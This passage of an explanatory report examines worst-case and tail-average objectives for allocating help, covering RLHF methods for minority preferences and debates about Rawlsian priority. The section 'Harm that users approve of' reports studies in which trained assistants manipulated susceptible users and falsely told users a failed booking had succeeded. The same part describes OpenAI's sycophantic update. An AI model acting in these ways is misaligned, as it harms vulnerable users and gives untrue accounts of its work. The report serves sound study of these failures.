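*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) points out that these conclusions rely mainly on simplified models with bell-curve distributions, and offers planners a way to explore the options for their own programme. In the real cases it describes, early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could achieve much of their benefit without predicting each student's risk, but outreach to prevent evictions worked substantially better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

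*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that targeting let eviction-prevention canvassers in St. Louis reach more high-risk properties than going door to door. This held even though the city is highly segregated, which might seem to concentrate risk enough for neighbourhood canvassing to work. The finding conflicts with an earlier theoretical model, in which individual predictions were worthwhile only when inequality between areas was low and the budget was large. That model assumed that planners could already identify and exclude the best-off people without predictions.

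Identifying everyone in need may not show whom a programme can help. Burgh and Melo compared their estimates with simpler ones that ignored the fact that men chose whether to finish college. The two sets of estimates were largely consistent about which men would have low wages without a degree (correlation 0.88), but their estimates of how much each man would gain from one were unrelated (correlation 0.003). The resulting rules for the lowest quarter differed for 26% of the men.

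## What happens when AI assistants are trained for the worst-served users?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from people's judgments of their answers, and the usual training method follows the majority when people disagree. In small experiments, training for the group with the lowest approval score gave minorities better answers, but people sometimes approve of answers that harm them.

### How a single reward follows the majority

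Developers start with a language model that can predict text, then usually train it in three further steps, known together as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Train the model on examples of good answers.
2. Show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. Then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. Train the assistant to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model in step 1.

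If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model usually assumes that

probability of preferring the first = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when groups of people want different things. The best-fitting single reward model predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of people choose a detailed answer over a short one 90% of the time, and the other 20% do so only 10% of the time. The model would predict that people choose the detailed answer 74% of the time, which is off by 16 percentage points for the majority and 64 for the minority.

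Step 3 then exaggerates the majority's lead. A 74% preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.05 points. If the penalty is weak (a weight of 0.1), training multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by e^(1.05/0.1), or about 35,000. Nearly everyone then gets detailed answers, including the people who wanted short ones.

With two groups, the error for one of them is (1 − share) × difference, where difference is the distance between the two groups' preferences. For the minority in the example, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to prove what they call an impossibility result. It sets a minimum for how much reward a group loses by using the shared assistant instead of one trained only for that group. This minimum rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more unusual.

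The result shows that a single reward can't serve such a group perfectly. But any assistant shared by groups that want different things will usually do worse for each group than one trained only for that group. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether another objective does better.

### Training for the lowest group reward

MaxMin-RLHF is a form of group DRO that infers the groups and uses rewards instead of losses:

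1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate the average reward of the assistant's answers for each group, and adjust the assistant to raise the lowest one. Repeat until training ends.

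In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the same review can satisfy both groups.

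The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 comparing answers in place of people. It covered three pairs of groups with different preferences, and each group had 30 simulated users for training. The clustering in steps 2 and 3 sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round.

Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the ratio of the two groups in one pair and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column below is the average of their figures, weighted by group size.

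| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model was less accurate than random guessing for the minority, although its overall accuracy was slightly higher than with equal groups.

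The next table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained assistant's answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences. The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Second | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
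| Third | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the second group than a single reward model trained on data split 10:1 between the two groups. But its own reward models were trained on an even mix of users, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on data split 1:1, which it beat by only 2 to 8 points. The test used just 50 requests, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

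### What the method assumes

The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance. If the developer chooses two but there is a small third group, its members end up in whichever of the two fits them better, and no reward model represents them. The clustering also needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

Only people who compare or rate answers can influence the result. Paid annotators may differ from the people who use the assistant, and a group that has given up on the assistant would be missing altogether.

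A less obvious problem is that comparisons don't show how well off anyone is. The formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but could stop that group from ever having the lowest reward. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that if one group's scores are always the lowest, training will largely ignore the others. They put the groups on a shared scale by adjusting each group's scores relative to the original model's answers. Even then, a point may not mean the same amount of wellbeing in each group, because people who choose very consistently get larger differences in score, whether or not the choice matters much to them.

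### When the worst-served group is also rare

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's choices alone, so it has little data to learn from when the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) gives a bound on the error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from the group. For a group that supplies 5% of the comparisons, the bound is about 4.4 times as large as for the other 95%. Training may then optimize the assistant for preferences that the group doesn't have.

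When Mukherjee and colleagues ran a version of the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes, MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20%. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's choices to learn common traits, such as a liking for correct answers. It then learns how much weight each group gives each trait.

They compared the methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed reasoning. The table shows how well the answers matched the minority's preferences, with higher scores being better.

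| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. With a 5% minority in the mathematics task, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat that model's 4.9% of the time, compared with 25.3% for SharedRep-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%. It also scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so something besides group size probably affected the results.

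Sharing data between groups can't replace data from each group. Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for SharedRep-RLHF that depends only on the total number of comparisons. This bound can't hold for every group, because if a group supplied no comparisons, nothing in the data would determine its weights. Their experiments also assume that developers know each person's group. When developers don't, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the clustering from MaxMin-RLHF. But Chakraborty and colleagues reported its success on groups of equal size, which is little evidence of whether it would find a group that makes up 1% of users.

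### Methods without group labels

Two newer methods avoid group labels, but neither aims to help the worst-off. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to give each opinion influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it. It defines a group as the people who share a favorite answer. Comparisons between pairs of answers don't reveal the size of such a group, but they put an upper limit on it. If 30% of people prefer answer C to answer A, at most 30% can have C as their favorite.

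The method finds the lowest such percentage for each answer and gives the answers in proportion to these limits. Limits of 60%, 40% and 30% add up to 130%, so the assistant would give the first answer 46% of the time, the second 31% and the third 23%. Each group's favorite then appears at least 77% (1/1.3) as often as the group's true share would require.

Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard RLHF, people preferred the recommended film to a random choice 78% of the time, but at least one group's favorite had no chance of being recommended. Under the proportional method, people preferred the recommended film only 60% of the time, but every group's favorite was recommended at least 49% as often as exact proportionality would require.

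A proportional share can still be very small. Suppose 950 users want answer A to a question, 50 want answer B, and the assistant can't tell the two groups apart. The table shows how often users get the answer they want under three rules.

| Rule | The 950 | The 50 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the more popular answer | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Give answers in proportion to support | 95% | 5% | 90.5% |
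| Maximize the lowest group's result | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Proportional influence keeps answer B from disappearing, but the 50 users who want it still get it only one time in twenty. Maximizing the lowest result gives it to them far more often, but makes results much worse for the other 950.

The second method, MixDPO (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Standard DPO assumes that everyone's choices respond equally strongly to differences in quality. MixDPO instead learns how much this strength varies, so weak or ambiguous preferences count for less. This can help a minority with strong preferences when the majority hardly cares.

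Imai and colleagues trained a small model on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from more than 1,500 people with varied backgrounds. Judged by a GPT-4 model, the trained model beat the starting model 51.1% of the time with standard DPO and 59.6% or 62.3% with two versions of MixDPO. Averages across demographic groups also improved. On another dataset, with less varied preferences, the MixDPO version that had scored 62.3% scored 58.2%, below standard DPO's 69.3%.

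MixDPO doesn't protect people who want the opposite of what most others want. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. In the example with answers A and B, MixDPO would still favor A.

The conflict between the 950 and the 50 would disappear if the assistant could tell which answer each person wanted. But overall figures can then be even more misleading. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of the same size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose a certain option. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second gets both groups badly wrong, but still matches the overall share of 50% exactly.

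### Harm that users approve of

An assistant that adapts to its users can learn to exploit some of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, trained the model on them, and used the updated model for the next round.

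In one setting, users talked to the assistant about temptations such as drug use or violence, as they might with a therapist. Some users' background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the simulation had these users reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior. The other users were independent and did not reward such encouragement.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior only with them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It still targeted them when the background information didn't call them gullible. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language were about the same as before training. Mixing in standard safety data improved those scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety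 data made up 75% of the training data.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues argue that their result would hold even if only a small share of real users gave this kind of feedback. They add that ratings from paid annotators carry less risk, because the assistant usually has no information about the annotator and can't single anyone out.

A worst-group objective based on approval would probably have made the problem worse. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of the experiment. Wellbeing is scored from 0 to 10.

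| Assistant's behavior | Approval, 98% of users | Approval, susceptible 2% | Average approval | Wellbeing, susceptible 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% | 6.0 |
| Encourages the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% | 4.0 |

Encouraging the susceptible users raises average approval by only 1.2 points, but it raises their own approval by 50 points, from 30% to 80%. With honest answers, their low approval makes them look like the worst-served group, so group DRO would concentrate on pleasing them, even though their wellbeing falls as their approval rises. If everyone's approval equals their group's figure, the tail average for the lowest 2% of users would also rise by 50 points.

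### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version could flatter people and also encourage anger and impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after the release.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results from users,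 a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI didn't publish approval rates for different groups, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a worst-group objective would have stopped the release. It could have helped if some group in the trial had clearly disliked the new version, which is possible, since user feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. But approval rates could not have revealed harm to people who liked being flattered. If such people made up even 2% of the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, there would be 10 million of them.

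Studies of real users suggest that such people exist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined rated conversations with an AI assistant and flagged those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users (roughly, to weaken their control over their own beliefs and decisions). The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This is evidence only about potential harm, since the ratings don't show what happened to the users afterwards.

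*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides more direct evidence. In its two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act considerately towards others. Participants still rated these answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Not everyone prefers flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. Developers may therefore get different results if they ask people which assistant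 is most useful rather than which they like.

Approval of a sycophantic answer doesn't prove that the answer did harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a person who has supported many people with severe depression and considers this kind of validation healing.

### Measuring harm separately

To find harm that users approve of, developers need a measure that doesn't depend on approval. They could have a second language model score each conversation for harm from 1 to 5, as Williams and colleagues did in some of their tests. If 2% of users had a score of 5 and everyone else had a score of 1, the overall average would be only 1.08. The tail average for the worst-affected 2% would be 5, which would reveal the problem without group labels.

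However, the tail average is only as accurate as the scores. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the second model was good at recognizing open encouragement of harmful behavior but often missed subtler manipulation. When they used it to remove harmful conversations from the training data, some harmful behavior remained and some changed form. In one setting, the assistant had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

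## Is the worst case the right thing to aim for?

Two common reasons for judging a policy by its worst results are caution, since the people it will affect may differ from the people in the data, and priority for those who are badly off. Both can lead to the tail average, but they can require different values of α, and an argument for one reason may not support the other.

### Caution and priority

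The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a classic account of caution in 1989, known as maxmin expected utility. A person has to choose an action without knowing the probabilities of the possible states of the world, but has a set C of probability distributions to consider. The value of an action f is

min over P in C of [ expected utility of f under P ]

and the person takes the action with the highest value. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and between 30% and 70% of them are red. If utility equals dollars, a bet that pays $100 on red has a value of 30, and so does the same bet on black. Tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on has a value of 50, because it wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

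Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by this rule. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two actions are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. The rule has the same form as DRO, with C as the uncertainty set. But the theorem is about how a single decision maker chooses under uncertainty, and it has no implications for how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

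The usual source for priority is the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Hashimoto and colleagues present their chi-square method as a direct application of Rawls's theory, with predictive accuracy as the resource to be shared. They also adopt his argument that such an arrangement is stable because minorities have reason to accept and sustain it. Fan and colleagues give the tail average both justifications, saying that it guards against differences between the people in a study and the people a policy will reach, and that it approaches Rawls's principle as α gets smaller.

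Caution can be a reason to aim for the worst case even when no group has a claim to priority. For example, a network's errors on waterbirds photographed on land matter because future pictures may include more such birds, not because anyone thinks the birds are owed better treatment.

The running example shows how the two reasons can support different decisions about people. Suppose a planner who cares only about the mean wants to introduce the change in a second city, where the share s of people who would fall from 7.0 to 5.0 could be anything from zero up to some limit. The mean after the change is 6.3 − 1.3s, while the lowest possible mean without it is 6.0. Under maxmin expected utility, the planner therefore rejects the change only if s could be above about 23%. If a survey then finds that the share is 5%, as in the first city, this planner no longer has an objection, but a planner who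 gives priority to the worst-off still does, because one person in twenty would fall to 5.0.

The two planners also differ in how they choose α. The first bases it on how much the population might change, and an α of 50% allows for any type of person to be twice as common as in the data. The second bases it on how small a group deserves protection. The change passes when α is 50% and fails when it is 5%.

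### Harsanyi's objection

Rawls's best-known argument for giving priority to the worst off is based on caution. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes it as a thought experiment in which people have to agree on their society's institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position, interests or talents. If they judge each arrangement by the worst position they might end up in, a rule known as maximin, they will choose the difference principle. Harsanyi, an economist who had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, accepts the veil of ignorance but rejects maximin.

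Harsanyi gives the example of choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of flying is death, so maximin rules out the Chicago job however unlikely a crash is. The tail average largely avoids this problem. Suppose the New York job is worth 40, the Chicago job 90 and death 0, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. With α = 5%, the tail average for Chicago is 89.998.

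Harsanyi's other examples concern priority between people. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. It would restore the first to full health, but would give the second, who has terminal cancer, only a few more months. The difference principle favors the second patient because they are worse off. In another, a very expensive treatment would slightly help one person with a severe intellectual disability, but society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. The principle requires society to fund the treatment, no matter how many people are denied higher education.

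The tail average can lead to the same kind of result. Suppose 50 people have a life satisfaction of 2.0 and 950 have 6.0. Plan A gives each of the 50 an extra 0.01 points, and plan B gives each of the 950 an extra point.

| | Before | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| The 950 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Mean | 5.80 | 5.80 | 6.75 |
| Tail average, α = 5% | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
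| Tail average, α = 6% | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.83 |

With α = 5%, a planner who maximizes the tail average chooses plan A, which creates half a point of life satisfaction in total, over plan B, which creates 950 points. With α = 6%, the planner chooses plan B. The objection therefore applies fully when badly off people fill the whole tail, but much less when they are only part of it, because some of the other people then count too.

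Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepts implications of this kind because, following Kant, he thinks people should treat each other as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replies that denying people a resource does not use them as a means if they had no prior right to it. He argues that if it did, putting someone's trivial need ahead of everyone else's important needs would be a worse case of the same wrong.

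### How far Rawls's reply reaches

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls no longer bases his defence of priority for the worst-off on caution. He calls the maximin criterion for fairness and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things" and gives reasons for the first that don't rely on the second. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses a later defence based on reciprocity, which measures whether everyone gains against an equal division of income and wealth. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about the correct use of decision theory. If so, the flight to Chicago is a good objection to extreme caution but does not refute priority for the worst-off.

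Rawls also replied to the medical and educational examples. Harsanyi quotes him as saying that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". It was never meant to tell doctors how to treat patients or universities how to treat students. Harsanyi responds that the examples work at any scale. A country also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, and this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asks at what number of people moral principles could change.

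Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make the difference, but the difference principle is also limited in what it compares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it ranks whole economic systems by how well the least advantaged class does in income, wealth, powers and positions. It applies only within limits set by equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It also concerns the least advantaged group, not the single worst-off person. *Who are the least advantaged* points out that Rawls called it a "limited aggregative principle", so gains and losses within that group can be added together.

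In that respect, the tail average is closer to Rawls's principle than maximin is, since it also takes the mean of a group, but a statistical tail is not a social class. Suppose everybody is at 2.0 for one year in twenty and at 6.5 the rest of the time, and 5% of people are having their bad year at any given moment. The tail average for α = 5% is then 2.0 every year, although everyone has the same average over the twenty years, 6.275, and no class is worse off than any other. The tail of a life satisfaction survey may consist largely of people who are ill, bereaved or newly divorced. Some of them are more like Harsanyi's cancer patient than like a class that a different economic system would make better off.

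Rawls's reply therefore offers little support to a hospital or job centre that maximizes a tail average, because it excludes such small-scale decisions. It offers even less to a speech recognizer, because accuracy is not one of the goods the principle distributes. Hashimoto and colleagues' use of Rawls works better as an analogy than as a justification. Planners who want to prioritize the lowest scores need a direct argument, for example that a point of life satisfaction matters more to someone at 2 than to someone at 7. This argument supports giving the worst-off extra weight, but not the absolute priority that produced plan A.

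### What the tail average ignores

The tail average gives equal weight to everyone below the cutoff and none to anyone above it. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that transferring wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. The tail average rises only if the transfer is from someone above the cutoff to someone below it.

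If ten people have scores of 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, and α is 40%, the tail consists of the four lowest scorers. The last column of the table shows an alternative, Gini welfare, which gives each person less weight the higher they rank.

| Change | Mean | Tail average | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.00 | 4.96 |
| One point moves from a person at 5 to the person at 2 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
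| One point moves from the person at 2 to the person at 4 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 4.94 |
| Everyone above 6 falls to 6 | 5.2 | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| One point moves from a person at 8 to the person at 2 | 6.0 | 4.25 | 5.10 |

Taking a point from the most miserable person and giving it to someone twice as satisfied, but still below the cutoff, leaves the tail average unchanged. Removing eight points from the people above the cutoff also leaves it unchanged, as long as they stay above it.

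This indifference is easier to defend as caution than as priority for the badly off. If the data might understate how common any type of person is by a factor of up to 1/α, the worst case gives everyone in the tail the same maximum weight. But anyone who cares about the badly off presumably cares most about those at the very bottom. Gini welfare satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, and Fan and colleagues show that it is a weighted average of the tail averages across all values of α. However, it loses the tail average's main advantage, because its value is no longer a lower bound on the mean of every group above a chosen size.

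### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a planner has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Requiring the groups to have the same mean rules out policy 1, even though nobody does better under the other two policies. In prediction, Chen and colleagues' result on noise implies that requiring equal error rates can have the same effect when outcomes are harder to predict for one group.

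Group DRO ranks policies 1 and 2 equally and policy 3 last. A worst-group objective permits levelling down but never requires it, because the objective can't improve unless somebody gains.

Rawls's stricter version, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on upwards, so it would choose policy 1. But leximin can be just as extreme as maximin. In an example from Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, it prefers scores of 6, 6 and 2 for three people to scores of 55, 5 and 2, so one point for the middle person outweighs 49 points for the top one. Adding the mean to the worst-group objective with a small weight would also rule out policy 2, without giving the middle person this much priority.

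Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, describe a case of levelling down by an AI assistant. A user has n preferences about, say, a holiday plan. The assistant can ask about k of them and has to guess the rest. If B guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

n − k − B

so answering a question costs as much as a correct guess is worth. Asking about everything gives all users exactly what they want, but leaves each of them with a utility of zero. This is perfect equality, and nobody is better off than if the assistant had guessed everything, since even a user for whom every guess is wrong would then be at zero.

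The result depends on how much each question reduces a user's utility. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting 0.3 per question. Asking about all ten left every user with a utility of 7, so equality no longer meant that everyone got nothing. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, but with a strong enough aversion to inequality, asking all ten was best.

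### Adjustable inequality aversion

Park and colleagues measure welfare with a formula that has a dial for inequality aversion, γ:

welfare = sum of u^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here u is each person's utility. When γ = 0, this is the ordinary sum of utilities. As γ approaches 1, it ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, and as γ grows further, it approaches maximin. Unlike the tail average, it gives everyone some weight at any finite γ, and it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle for any γ above zero.

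Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, use an equivalent parameter, γ, to choose a small set of measurements to collect across several populations. In one test, they chose six of 2,110 signals derived from internet searches for symptoms, and each of 43 US states used the same six to estimate its current COVID-19 hospital admissions. Raising γ from 0 to 2 left the average improvement over a model with no signals at about 0.64, but increased the improvement in the worst-served state from about 0.16 to 0.22. Extra protection can therefore leave the average almost unchanged, although it lowered the average considerably in the job-training programme.

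The states in this test were labelled groups. Applying the formula to individual scores needs no labels, but it protects a small group only at an extreme value of γ. In the running example, the harmful change passes unless γ is above about 12.7. At that level, a person with a score of 3 counts more than 6,000 times as much as a person with a score of 6. The median respondent in Layard and Oparina's survey had a γ of roughly 0.5. When γ is 1 or more, a single score of 0 also makes the formula break down, unless the planner adds a small constant to every score.

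This suggests that we need a reason other than a general dislike of inequality to protect the 50 people in the running example. One possible reason is that a policy shouldn't seriously harm a small group for modest gains to the majority.

### Who should choose α?

Fan and colleagues advise planners to choose α using knowledge of the problem. That knowledge can indicate how large the groups at risk might be and how precise an estimate the data allow, but it can't settle how small a group can be and still deserve protection. With an α of 5%, a group making up 1% of the population could be at 0 while the tail average is 4, if everyone else in the tail is at 5.

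The choice of α is therefore a value judgement, much like the one that divided Rawls and Harsanyi. People behind the veil of ignorance who assume an equal chance of being anyone will maximize the mean, which corresponds to α = 1. If they consider only the worst position, α approaches 0. Statistical expertise gives no reason to prefer any particular value in between.

Developers are poorly placed to choose α alone, because a larger α needs less data and usually makes a high average easier to achieve, which gives them a reason to protect fewer groups. A public body that answers to the people affected has a better claim to decide, but it can't consult a hidden group directly because nobody knows who belongs to it. A randomly selected panel of 100 people has a 99% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but only a 63% chance for a group that makes up 1%.

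Whoever chooses α should do so before seeing the results. In the running example, the verdict changes at an α of about 22%, so anyone who chooses α afterwards is in effect choosing the verdict. Publishing the tail average for many values of α would let others see where the verdict changes. Fan and colleagues' method can estimate these averages for any policy, whatever objective the planner used to choose it.

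### Objective, constraint or alarm

A planner can use the tail average as the objective, as a constraint, or as an alarm. With the constraint, the planner maximizes the mean among policies that don't lower the tail average. With the alarm, the planner picks the policy with the highest mean, but investigates before going ahead if the tail average falls. The table applies each option to two earlier examples, with α = 5%.

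| Use of the tail average | Plan A or plan B | The change in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Plan A | Rejected |
| Constraint | Plan B | Rejected |
| Alarm | Plan B, no investigation | Investigated first |

The constraint avoids Harsanyi's objection in this case, because a tiny gain for the worst-off no longer outweighs large gains for others. It also gives weight to people above the cutoff, since they count in the mean. But a tiny loss can still block a large gain. The constraint would rule out plan B if it lowered the 50 people's scores by even 0.01, so a planner may want to allow small falls. The constraint also doesn't help people who are already badly off, and they stay at 2.0 under plan B.

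A policy can instead be chosen under a constraint that limits harm directly. In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) looks for the policy with the largest total gain among those whose total harm is at most η. Harm here is the expected loss among people whose recorded characteristics predict that treatment is worse for them than no treatment. The cap can therefore miss individuals who lose from treatment when people with the same recorded characteristics gain on average.

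Bong shows that a strict cap can burden people it was not aimed at. In the example, a programme helps people build a credit record and admits those whose predicted benefit is above a threshold. Applicants can improve their records, for example by joining someone else's credit card account, without changing how much the programme would help them. Suppose one group can raise its predicted benefit by 0.90, and another, which finds such steps harder, by only 0.35. To keep out everyone the programme would harm, a common threshold has to be 0.90. People in the second group then get in only if their true benefit is at least 0.55, so the programme rejects many people it would help.

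If the groups are the same size and benefits are evenly spread, a threshold of 0.625 gives the largest total gain. It admits some people in the first group who lose up to 0.275 and excludes some in the second who would gain up to 0.275. Separate thresholds of 0.90 for the first group and 0.35 for the second would avoid both errors, but using them requires a label for each person's group.

Using the tail average as an alarm requires the least agreement about values, because the planner doesn't have to decide in advance how much a fall in it matters. Investigating a fall can also show what the average can't, such as whether the low scores are noise, whether the policy caused them and whether the people concerned have anything in common. This use gives the tail average a modest role, similar to the one Harsanyi gave maximin, which he rejected as a moral principle but accepted as a practical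 approximation in areas such as income tax, where it can put a rough limit on the right answer.

The alarm is useful only if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic update despite some expert testers' doubts. Planners would need a second alarm based on estimated effects, such as Kallus's upper bound, because the tail average misses harm to people who start out well off.
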